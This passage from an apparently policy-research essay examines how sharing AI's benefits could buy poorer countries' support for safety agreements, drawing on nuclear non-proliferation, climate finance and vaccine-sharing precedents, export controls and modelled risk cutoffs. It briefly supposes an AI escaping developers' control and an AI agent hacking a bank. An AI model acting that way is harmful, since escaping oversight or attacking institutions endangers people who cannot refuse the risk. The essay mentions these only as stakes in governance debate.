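The non-nuclear countries had one good chance to demand more, in 1995, when the NPT's original 25-year term ended and its members had to decide whether to renew it. The non-nuclear countries agreed to make it permanent in return for promises that included regular reviews and a ban on nuclear tests. After that, they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

### How shared reactors helped India's test

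India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor called CIRUS. Canada had supplied the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not inspect the reactor. American programmes had also trained many Indian nuclear scientists. India built its own plant to extract the plutonium. It described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion, the kind that Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to make available.

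India had not signed the NPT, so it broke no obligation under that treaty. The suppliers had provided technology years earlier, relying on little more than India's promises, and couldn't take back what India had learned. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions for sales.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual rules, allowing it to import nuclear fuel and reactors without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner. Countries that had complied with the treaty for decades could see that a country outside it had obtained both nuclear weapons and nuclear trade.

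Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, but so did American security guarantees, the cost of a weapons programme and the moral taboo against the bomb. It is therefore hard to say how much the treaty's offer of technology restrained countries, but members spent little money on it, which suggests that the effect was small.

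### Proposals for AI

Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the Windfall Clause report, has also proposed an AI version of the nuclear bargain. In his *Chips for Peace* (2024), the United States and its allies would share AI with countries that agreed to regulate it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies on trade and proposes a new International AI Organization to certify that countries regulate AI properly. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a policy essay, treats American AI as something to exchange for specific concessions. The most recent of these proposals, the University of Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), combines sharing with limits on dangerous capabilities.

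| Proposal | What countries would receive | What they would have to do | Penalty for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chips for Peace* | Cheaper use of frontier models, computing power to run them, training, cash | Regulate frontier AI at home and help keep dangerous systems from non-members | Expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier chips and software |
| Certification | Trade in AI products, help with monitoring, safe AI technology | Put international standards into law and enforce them | Loss of export markets and imported chips |
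| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Money, supervised use of models, security guarantees, a say in some decisions | Join a safety coalition or stop certain high-risk projects | Sanctions or forfeited deposits, agreed in advance |
| Oxford framework | A share of economic gains, technology and training | Prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities | None given in the published abstract |

O'Keefe would let recipients help decide what they receive, partly because some people in poorer countries feel that the IAEA's programmes never met their aims. Members would check each other's compliance through international inspections, peer reviews and their own intelligence services.

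*Chips for Peace* improves on the NPT because developer countries would have to regulate their own laboratories, whereas the NPT only required the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. But the other members could not easily expel the United States for breaking the rules, because its companies lead in AI chips, cloud computing and models. O'Keefe accepts that governments might regulate their own leading firms leniently, and that they may be even less willing to restrain government AI projects. The plan also sets no minimum for what rich members must share, so a non-developer country could not work out how much risk it should accept in return.

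Trager and colleagues model their approach on aviation. If a country fails to meet international safety standards, the American aviation authority can ban its airlines from operating in the United States. Under their proposal, certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Each government would inspect its own firms, so a country that develops AI wouldn't have to reveal its laboratories' secrets to foreigners.

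In a stronger version, a country could keep its own certificate only if its laws imposed these trade restrictions. Governments normally prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a country that breaks the rules. Under this version, a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to change its own laws and risk losing its certificate. However, Trager and colleagues warn that if a very large market left, other countries might follow until, at most, only the weaker version survived.

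Support for using trade comes from a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. The exceptions were mainly treaties on trade and finance, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites this finding and argues that import rules adopted by both the United States and China would give other states a powerful reason to sign a safety agreement. That seems plausible, although trade treaties may have succeeded because governments already wanted what was in them.

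Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing could also make countries less reluctant to join safety agreements. A country with a young AI industry may fear that international safety rules would hold the industry back, and access to better systems could make up for that. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest a joint body that would develop or buy advanced AI and offer it to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. They call the idea speculative.

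*Sharing the AI Windfall* separates sharing benefits from sharing power. Sharing money or a medical AI model would roughly preserve the balance of power between two countries, whereas sharing a vote on how to use the most advanced AI would change it. The essay suggests that benefits might be enough to bring countries into a safety coalition, but that the United States would probably have to share power to persuade China to stop building the most advanced systems. This agrees with the race models, in which money does little to reassure a government that fears domination.

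Some draft treaties are much firmer about restricting AI than about sharing its benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would limit the computing power used to train a model, but its members would only have to "collaborate in good-faith" towards effective measures for sharing the benefits. The nuclear powers accepted a similar duty on disarmament under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and non-nuclear countries are still waiting for them to disarm.

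### What other countries can withhold

A country that develops AI has little reason, apart from generosity, to offer anything for an agreement unless other countries can withhold something it wants. Equipment is the clearest example. O'Keefe notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for advanced AI chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes 90% of those chips. Other countries could close their markets, refuse to supply energy or data-centre sites, or threaten to build dangerous AI themselves.

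The two-group example gives a rough idea of what such a threat is worth. Suppose the AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and other countries can delay it by refusing to sell equipment. The developer would permanently give up part of its gain to avoid the delay. The table shows the most it would give up, with future welfare discounted at 2% a year as in Jones's calculation.

| Delay that others could impose | Largest share of its gain the developer would give up | Other countries' risk cutoff if it paid that much |
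|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 4% | 3.4% |
| 5 years | 19% | 9.4% |
| 10 years | 34% | 13.4% |
| 20 years | 53% | 17.5% |

The threat would be believable, because at a 5% risk of catastrophe the other countries would rather have no AI than AI whose gains they don't share. The developer would transfer less to avoid a delay if it could use the time to make the AI safer, and more if it feared that a rival would overtake it while it waited. Even to avoid a twenty-year delay, it would not make the 65% transfer at which the cutoffs meet.

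But few countries could impose a delay of several years. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply most of the equipment and chips that the United States can't make, and they have less than 3% of the world's people. The Gulf states can offer energy and money, and India has a large market, but a country like Malawi has almost nothing to withhold. A bargain based on leverage would therefore pay the countries that need the money least.

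Poorer countries could gain leverage by acting together. If fifty of them jointly refused to import uncertified AI, developers would have a reason to meet their terms, though each country would be tempted to make a separate deal. They could also promise not to host laboratories that wanted to escape regulation elsewhere. They would give up little by promising this today, but the promise could become valuable if training a dangerous model became cheap. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) instead proposes a single international laboratory owned by many countries. Member states would share its economic gains, even if they could not see its internal research.

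Competition between suppliers helps recipients get better terms but can weaken the safety rules. A country that dislikes American conditions may be able to get Chinese AI without them, just as countries that wanted nuclear reactors could once turn to Moscow. O'Keefe says that his plan might have to compete with Chinese offers with looser conditions, and that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined.

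Leverage also runs out once the AI works, because nobody can then delay it, but the payments in the table would have to continue forever. ASML's machines need servicing and spare parts, so the Netherlands would keep some influence until the developer could make its own. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a more extreme case, in which AI makes its owner so powerful that it can break any agreement with few consequences. Countries that expected this might refuse a deal that would otherwise benefit both sides.

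Other countries should therefore collect as much as they can before the AI exists. The essay recommends taking small steps that either side could reverse, and having a third party hold valuable assets that it would hand over if the developer broke its promise. Neither would be easy to arrange for a payment as large as half the gain from AI.

### How sharing could spread the danger

A country that received AI technology could do what India did with its reactor. O'Keefe worries that a member might leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. He therefore wants the benefits to be useful to the recipient but of little help to a country that breaks the rules.

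Chips are especially difficult to share safely because the same ones can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests giving poorer countries more computing power for the sake of equality. It also reports a concern that international agreements on the use of computing power will be harder to reach if many more states have it.

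Sharing could also speed up a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5 runs a 50% risk of disaster. If shared technology helped the second team cut that lead to 0.1, the risk would rise to 80%. Dennis and colleagues similarly argue that a country too far behind to compete might join the race if it received enough help.

The usual reply is that a developer can let others use its AI without handing over the model. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, watches for misuse and can cut off any customer. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists further precautions, such as offering models one to three generations old, limiting how fast they run, or sharing only systems built for a single purpose, such as healthcare.

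| What the supplier shares | Whether the supplier can take it back | How it could spread danger |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | No | Anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build on it |
| Chips | Rarely, though it can stop supplying new ones | The owner can train its own model |
| Computing power in the supplier's data centre | Yes | A customer may disguise a dangerous training run |
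| Supervised use of a model | Yes | Users may misuse the answers or train an imitation on them |
| Results, such as new medicines | No | Usually very little |

Supervised use is clearly safer than releasing weights, but it still carries risks. Ho and colleagues note that developers may struggle to stop others from imitating a widely used model or stealing its weights. A supplier would also have to recognise misuse.

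Defenders of open weights say that supervised use leaves too much power with the supplier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open models let people in developing regions study frontier AI, adapt it to their needs, and keep using it whatever the original developer later decides. But the framework accepts that whether a particular model should be open also depends on how much danger its release would add.

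Controls built into chips might offer a compromise. In principle, they could let a chip run approved models but block its use in a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such controls and cites Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips. O'Keefe says that nobody yet knows how well these controls would withstand a determined government. Recipients might also suspect that the supplier could use them to disable chips their hospitals depend on. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, but those countries will want to know who controls the flows.

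Medicines and other finished results largely avoid the problem. A vaccine that AI helped to design can save lives in a country without access to the model, and the supplier can't take back the knowledge of how to make it. Under the MAGIC proposal, the laboratory's first products would probably be scientific breakthroughs, which it would have to check for safety before release. Recipients would still depend on the developer for the next discovery and would not gain the ability to build AI themselves, which many governments want for its own sake.

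Access to AI models is also worth little to people who lack the internet connection, money or electricity to use them. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. In January 2025 they estimated that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling quickly, but even if a model were free, a government might reasonably ask for help with electricity supply first.

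### How easily suppliers withdraw access

The ability to cut off a customer makes supervised use safer, but it also makes the promise of access less reliable. A recent American export rule shows how quickly a government can use this power. Chinese laboratories had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use Nvidia's chips without importing them. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

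The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The rule may also force the countries that host these data centres to choose between American chips and Chinese customers.

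China has begun to restrict exports too. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Even before a final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

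The Chinese draft therefore makes the same distinction as the defenders of supervised use. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models that run in China, though the government could later cut off their access, while companies would face controls on placing restricted models abroad. Countries that have already downloaded open Chinese models can keep them, but they have no assurance that the next generation will be open.

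These rules are imperfect evidence about how a supplier would treat a partner, because the United States aimed its rule at a rival and neither country had promised anyone permanent access. But friendly countries have also faced sudden changes. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended new tiers that would treat India, Israel and Poland better and use chips to "cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states".

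Under such a system, a country's access would depend on its relationship with Washington as well as on how safely it used AI. Trager and colleagues concede that certification would probably be necessary for buying advanced chips but not sufficient, because exporters also consider other factors. A country could therefore pass every safety inspection and still not get the chips, which weakens its reason to accept the inspections.

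Suppliers may also limit what even close partners receive. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) supports building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in computing power. Such limits make sense for a supplier worried about its own security, but they also mean that recipients are unlikely to become the supplier's equals through the bargain.

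Even a small yearly chance of losing access greatly reduces its value. Suppose that access is worth as much to non-developer countries as the 65% transfer in the two-group example, which gives them a cutoff of 19%. If they see a 2% chance each year of losing it for good, the expected benefit halves and their cutoff falls to 11%, as it did with a 50% chance of never being paid. If the yearly chance is 10%, the cutoff is below 5%.

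The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, which Ho and colleagues mention as a possible model, offers a partial remedy. The bank keeps a reserve of uranium in Kazakhstan. Members that comply with inspections can buy from it if their usual supply fails and they can't replace it on the market, so they have less reason to enrich uranium themselves. An AI version might keep chips and tested models in several countries under international control, for use by any member that has followed the safety rules.

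Such a reserve would be harder to maintain than a store of uranium, which keeps for decades. AI chips become outdated within a few years and models within months, so somebody would have to restock the reserve continually. The United States would also have to license the chips, and could stop doing so.

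## International funds and state pledges for AI access

Most of the AI help that governments have offered poorer countries doesn't depend on safety rules. The most ambitious plan covering every region is a United Nations fund for skills, data and computing power, with a target of $3 billion. By early December 2026, no government or company appeared to have pledged any money to it. China and the United States have made separate offers, mainly of training, software and technology for sale.

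### The UN fund

UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts, in October 2023 to advise on international rules for AI. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body proposed a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would give countries in every region enough skill and equipment to adapt AI models to local needs and join international work on AI.

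The experts also worried about who makes the decisions. Only seven of the UN's 193 members belonged to all seven recent AI governance initiatives that the experts examined, and 118 belonged to none, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. The UN warned in a press release that AI's effects risked "being imposed on most people without their having any say".

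Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, in the same month as the report. In it, they asked Guterres to suggest voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries develop the ability to use and build AI, but they did not create the fund. The UN's tracking page for this task, *Objective 5.9*, lists the first milestone as completed because Guterres submitted his suggestions.

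Guterres makes those suggestions in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), and proposes starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. He sorts countries into five tiers of AI development and would first help those at the bottom, where electricity and internet connections are often unreliable. He aims to move a group of them up one tier within two to four years. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The fund could close once it had met its goals, unlike the permanent transfer in the two-group example.

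Most of the money would come from voluntary contributions by governments and charities. Guterres also suggests that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, reaching the fund's $3 billion target would take $6 trillion of transactions. His model is an airline ticket charge, compulsory in France and other countries, that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. At that pace, the AI fund would need more than 20 years to reach its target. Unlike the ticket charge, the technology companies' donations would be voluntary, so they could stop at any time.

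A stronger option would use bonds. Donor governments would sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and investors would lend against those pledges so that recipients got the money at once. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, nearly doubled its funding in the first five years of such a scheme. Countries receiving money from an AI bond would have little reason to worry about donors breaking their pledges, because investors would bear that risk.

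But like OpenAI's grants to farmers, this money would not raise a country's risk cutoff, because it would arrive whether or not anyone built more powerful AI. If donors made their payments depend on the AI succeeding, investors would charge more for the risk of getting nothing back.

### Pledged and paid

Guterres named the $3 billion target in February 2026 at India's AI summit, where he called it less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report on a summit in Barbados, shows that the fund was still only a proposal on 23 November. Guterres leaves office at the end of December,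 so his successor will have to raise the money.

The Barbados summit ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Xinhua gives no amount of money for either the investment or the pools.

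Some announcements outside the UN are much larger. In 2025 an African summit resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, about $40 for each person on the continent. According to the United Nations report, it was unclear where the money for several recent announcements would come from. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might get nothing from the schemes announced so far. The report also mentions the European Union's €200 billion programme, but that is for investment in Europe.

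The more definite commitments are small. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI projects in poor countries, starting in Africa. In 2024 the US State Department and eight technology companies announced more than $100 million for computing access, training and local data. The total that donors have paid out is hard to tell, partly because they do not report to a common register. Guterres has proposed a platform where they would share information and measure results in the same way.

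If donors met the UN fund's $3 billion target, the fund would have 39 cents for each person outside the developer country in the two-group example. The 65% transfer that makes the cutoffs equal is about $75 trillion a year, or $3 billion every 21 minutes. Even if the fund paid out $3 billion every year after AI succeeded, the other countries' cutoff would rise by only 0.0015 percentage points.

The fund could have a larger effect if its training and equipment helped people benefit from AI that others had built. If better skills and connections doubled the 5% gain they get without any transfer, their cutoff would rise from 1.2% to 2.3%. The extra gain is worth $300 per person per year, a lot to expect from a one-time investment of 39 cents. Guterres hopes the fund will later attract development loans and private investment, and most of any such gain would have to come from that money.

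### Offers from China, India's summit and the United States

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised 30 countries the use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. Both promises appear in *Fair access and shared benefits* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. Divided evenly among about 130 developing countries, the training places would come to seven or eight per country each year.

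MAZU may be worth more than the courses, because warnings can save lives and extending the system to another country costs relatively little once it has been built.

China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization that month. Its 29 founding members signed an agreement to establish it, which gives it a firmer legal basis than a summit speech would. China announced the training places and weather warnings unilaterally, so there is no sign that a member could enforce them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists several General Assembly resolutions, including an earlier one on AI capacity-building that China sponsored, but such resolutions don't oblige anyone to pay.

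Dozens of governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026. The declaration refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which encourages wider access to the basic resources for building and using AI. The Charter is explicitly voluntary and non-binding, so a government that endorsed the declaration could share nothing without breaking it.

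The United States mostly offers to sell AI to other countries. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export packages of American chips, models and applications, with government loans and guarantees for some buyers. This could bring AI to countries that would otherwise struggle to afford it. But by its own terms, the order creates no legally enforceable rights, and a later president could revoke it.

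American officials have firmly opposed international control of AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Donald Trump dismissed the idea of a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2026. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Neither man was talking about the UN fund, and a government could reject global rules but still give money. Still, a binding duty to pay through the UN looks very unlikely under this administration.

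### The climate finance precedent

Proposals for sharing AI's gains resemble the pledge rich countries made at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The pledge was part of a bargain in which developing countries would also act on their emissions and report what they had done. In both cases, the countries that profited most from a dangerous activity would help others who faced the danger.

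The OECD found that rich countries raised $83.3 billion in climate finance for developing countries in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. They first met their target of $100 billion a year in 2022, two years late, when they raised $115.9 billion. The OECD published the 2022 figure in May 2024, so recipients learned that the target had been met only four years after the deadline.

Recipients and donors still disagree about what should have counted. The original promise allowed public and private money from "a wide variety of sources" but set no rules for valuing each kind. The OECD counts a loan at its full value even though the borrower must repay it, and loans made up 69% of the public money in 2022. Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity, tried to count only the real financial effort behind the climate projects and estimated the true value for 2022 at between $28 billion and $35 billion.

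India raised the same problem in 2015, when its finance ministry rejected an OECD estimate that climate finance had averaged $57 billion a year in 2013 and 2014. The ministry said the only firm number was the $2.2 billion that special climate funds had paid out. India's figure left out a lot of real spending through other channels, but the promise didn't define climate finance well enough to settle the argument.

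These figures give a rough idea of how recipients might discount an AI promise. If developers promised the 65% transfer but delivered only 83% of it, the share of their pledge that donors delivered in 2020 by the OECD's count, the non-developer countries' cutoff would be about 18% instead of 19%. If developers delivered only the share that Oxfam found in 2022, the cutoff would be about 10%. Disagreement over accounting could therefore matter more than a two-year delay.

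The climate promise was also far easier to keep, because it cost about 0.2% of rich countries' yearly output, while the AI transfer would take 59% of the developer country's consumption after the boom. There is little reason to expect a government that found 0.2% difficult to pay 59%. The developer country would still be about four times richer than before, which might make its voters more generous, but voters usually compare a payment with what they have now.

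The table shows what payments of various sizes would do in the two-group example if they arrived every year once AI had succeeded:

| Yearly payment | Amount per person outside the developer country | Rise in those countries' risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion, the whole target of the UN fund | $0.39 | 0.0015 percentage points |
| $100 billion, the 2009 climate promise | $13 | 0.05 percentage points |
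| $300 billion, the climate goal for 2035 | $39 | 0.15 percentage points |
| $75 trillion, the transfer at which the cutoffs meet | $9,750 | 18 percentage points |

Governments agreed on the $300 billion climate goal in 2024, after developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. India's negotiator called the agreement an optical illusion.

The donors had not divided the original $100 billion among themselves, so each could blame the others for the shortfall, and no recipient could identify the government that had broken the promise. A single country's pledge is easier to check, but the country can still withdraw it. The United States pledged $6 billion to the Green Climate Fund under Presidents Obama and Biden and had paid $2 billion when the Trump administration cancelled the rest in 2025.

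The UN's AI fund could run into the same disputes. Guterres would accept gifts in kind and combine grants with development bank loans. A company might then count free computing time at its list price, even if it had spare capacity and the gift cost it very little. Donors could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on each country's share, and on how to value loans and equipment, before announcing a total.

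*UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* quotes Wendy Hall, a computer scientist on the UN advisory body, who fears that delaying the AI fund could repeat what happened with climate change. She argues that developed countries handled climate change in a way that left poorer ones unable to address it.

### What non-developer countries want

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva in July 2026 for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI.

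The Dialogue could not approve money for the fund or restrict a laboratory. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that the next session will be in New York in May 2027 and that its co-chairs will try to find common ground on priorities. This pace is slow compared with AI development. The Center also points out that including every country makes the forum legitimate but makes agreement on anything substantial harder.

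Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (2026), governments generally put capacity-building first, while most other groups, including charities, academics and companies, put safety first. This difference fits the argument that poorer countries have the most to gain from AI if they can get a share of it, but it is weak evidence about how much risk their governments would accept. A minister may ask for training simply because the UN seems more likely to provide it than to restrain OpenAI.

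In *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for existing commitments to come with financing and measurable progress. These countries are asking for the means to build AI as well as access to it. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

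Some civil society groups reject the idea that poorer countries should wait for rich ones to share. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from the Forum and the Global South Alliance, argues that people in the South already supply minerals, energy and badly paid labour for AI without having any power over it. The two groups call for publicly owned computing power, an end to corporate impunity, and AI agreements that adopt a principle from climate law. Under that principle, all countries share responsibility for a problem, but those that contributed more to it and have more resources do more to address it. On that view, a transfer from the developer country would be an obligation, and recipients would owe nothing in return.

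Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, warns that heavily indebted governments have little room for costly industrial policies to build AI at home. He thinks they could gain more by improving governance and helping businesses use existing AI. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests creating a global centre for technology transfer and technical help, and putting AI provisions into trade agreements. Specific provisions would give recipients firmer rights than a summit declaration.

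Other demands concern control. Guterres says that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Mottley agreed with an interviewer in Barbados that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. She also agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

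A kill switch of that kind would protect Barbados from failures in systems that Barbadians use, but not from an AI that escaped control in California or Shenzhen, because cutting off local access would leave the system running elsewhere. To refuse that danger, Barbados would need a say over whether the laboratory built the AI. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have asked for something closer to this, a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

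### Benefits without a link to the danger

None of these schemes bases what a country receives on the catastrophic risk it bears. The UN fund would choose recipients by how little AI capacity they have, and China offers training places to countries because they are developing. Donors would owe no more under either scheme if frontier AI became twice as dangerous, so the schemes give them no financial reason to make it safer.

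Governments mostly discuss the danger in meetings that are not about AI access. In September 2026, the Security Council held its first session on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. Non-developer countries are not part of it, though an incident could affect them too.

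The Barbados summit came closest to linking the sharing of AI's benefits with its catastrophic risk. Participants supported both an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and more investment in poorer countries. Guterres asked governments to develop a framework within a year that would combine independent evaluation of advanced models with help for every country to apply the rules. That help would pay for testing and oversight but wouldn't compensate countries for the remaining risk, and the plan doesn't tie developers' payments to how dangerous their systems are.

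Climate negotiations suggest why rich governments might resist such a link. After decades of requests from small island states, governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund for loss and damage from climate change. This came closer to paying countries for a danger that others had caused. Rich countries insisted that contributions were voluntary and were neither compensation nor an admission of liability, and by the end of 2025 they had pledged less than $1 billion. The United States would probably be at least as reluctant to sign an AI agreement that described US payments as compensation for endangering everyone else.

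## Promises to share pandemic vaccines

Vaccines are the closest precedent for a promise to share something valuable before it exists. A few countries make most of the world's supply, and in a pandemic every country wants it at once. Governments have argued since 2007 about how to divide future vaccines. In the two pandemics since then, H1N1 influenza in 2009 and COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the early doses.

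### Indonesia withholds its viruses

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of laboratories that collects influenza viruses from around the world, tracks how they change and passes them to vaccine makers. Countries used to send samples without asking for anything in return. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that had hit the country hard.

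*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces the decision to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia gave to the WHO. The WHO also admitted that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that poor countries gave away their viruses and then couldn't afford the products companies made from them.

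The refusal endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists needed the samples to follow the virus and update their tests. Indonesia defended it by citing the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over their genetic resources. Fidler thinks the convention was a poor fit, since it protects plants and animals that communities have looked after, whereas everybody wanted to be rid of this virus. But the law did not clearly oblige Indonesia to share the samples, and others needed them.

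In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to six countries, including Indonesia, to help them make and stockpile vaccines, but Indonesia continued to withhold its H5N1 viruses. In May the WHO's member states passed a resolution calling for vaccines to be shared more fairly, and in September Indonesia resumed sharing some viruses, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007).

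Governments were still arguing about binding terms when a different influenza virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009. As Fidler recounts in *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (2010), rich countries placed advance orders for almost all the vaccine that companies could make. Australia told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. On 17 September the United States pledged to donate 10% of the vaccine it bought. Six weeks later, with production behind schedule, it said Americans at risk would come first.

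Rich countries pledged donations only after learning that adults needed one dose instead of two and that the virus was fairly mild. Fidler predicted that governments would be even less willing to share vaccines in a severe pandemic. He also saw no obvious route to a global agreement, but governments reached one the following year.

### The 2011 influenza framework

In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* explains that the framework is a resolution and is not itself binding, but provides for contracts that are. Countries send potentially pandemic influenza viruses to the WHO's network, and any company or university outside the network that receives one must sign a contract with the WHO.

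A vaccine maker has to choose at least two commitments from a list. According to the contract template, *SMTA 2*, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as doses are produced, or reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO can negotiate a figure between 5% and 20%. During a pandemic, the WHO would distribute these doses according to health risk and need, giving priority to developing countries.

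By July 2026 the WHO had signed such contracts with 17 vaccine makers, which together should produce about 87% of the world's pandemic influenza vaccine. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, who all work for the WHO, estimate in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (2026) that these contracts secure about 11% of world output. In the best case that would be 940 million doses in the first year, enough to protect about 6% of the world's population if each person needed two doses.

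The WHO has more than 100 contracts in all, according to its page *15 years of PIP implementation*. Most are with universities and research institutes, which don't have to offer anything. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* reports that 29 of them have still offered something, usually training.

Companies that use the network also make yearly payments based on their sales of seasonal flu vaccine. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* says that the payments are not obligatory but that most manufacturers make them. They have raised more than $350 million, or about four cents for each person alive. The WHO has used the money to strengthen laboratories, regulators and pandemic plans in 86 countries. Rawlings and colleagues report that 47 of the 48 countries that received help with regulation went on to license a COVID-19 vaccine, though nearly every country licensed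 one, with or without such help.

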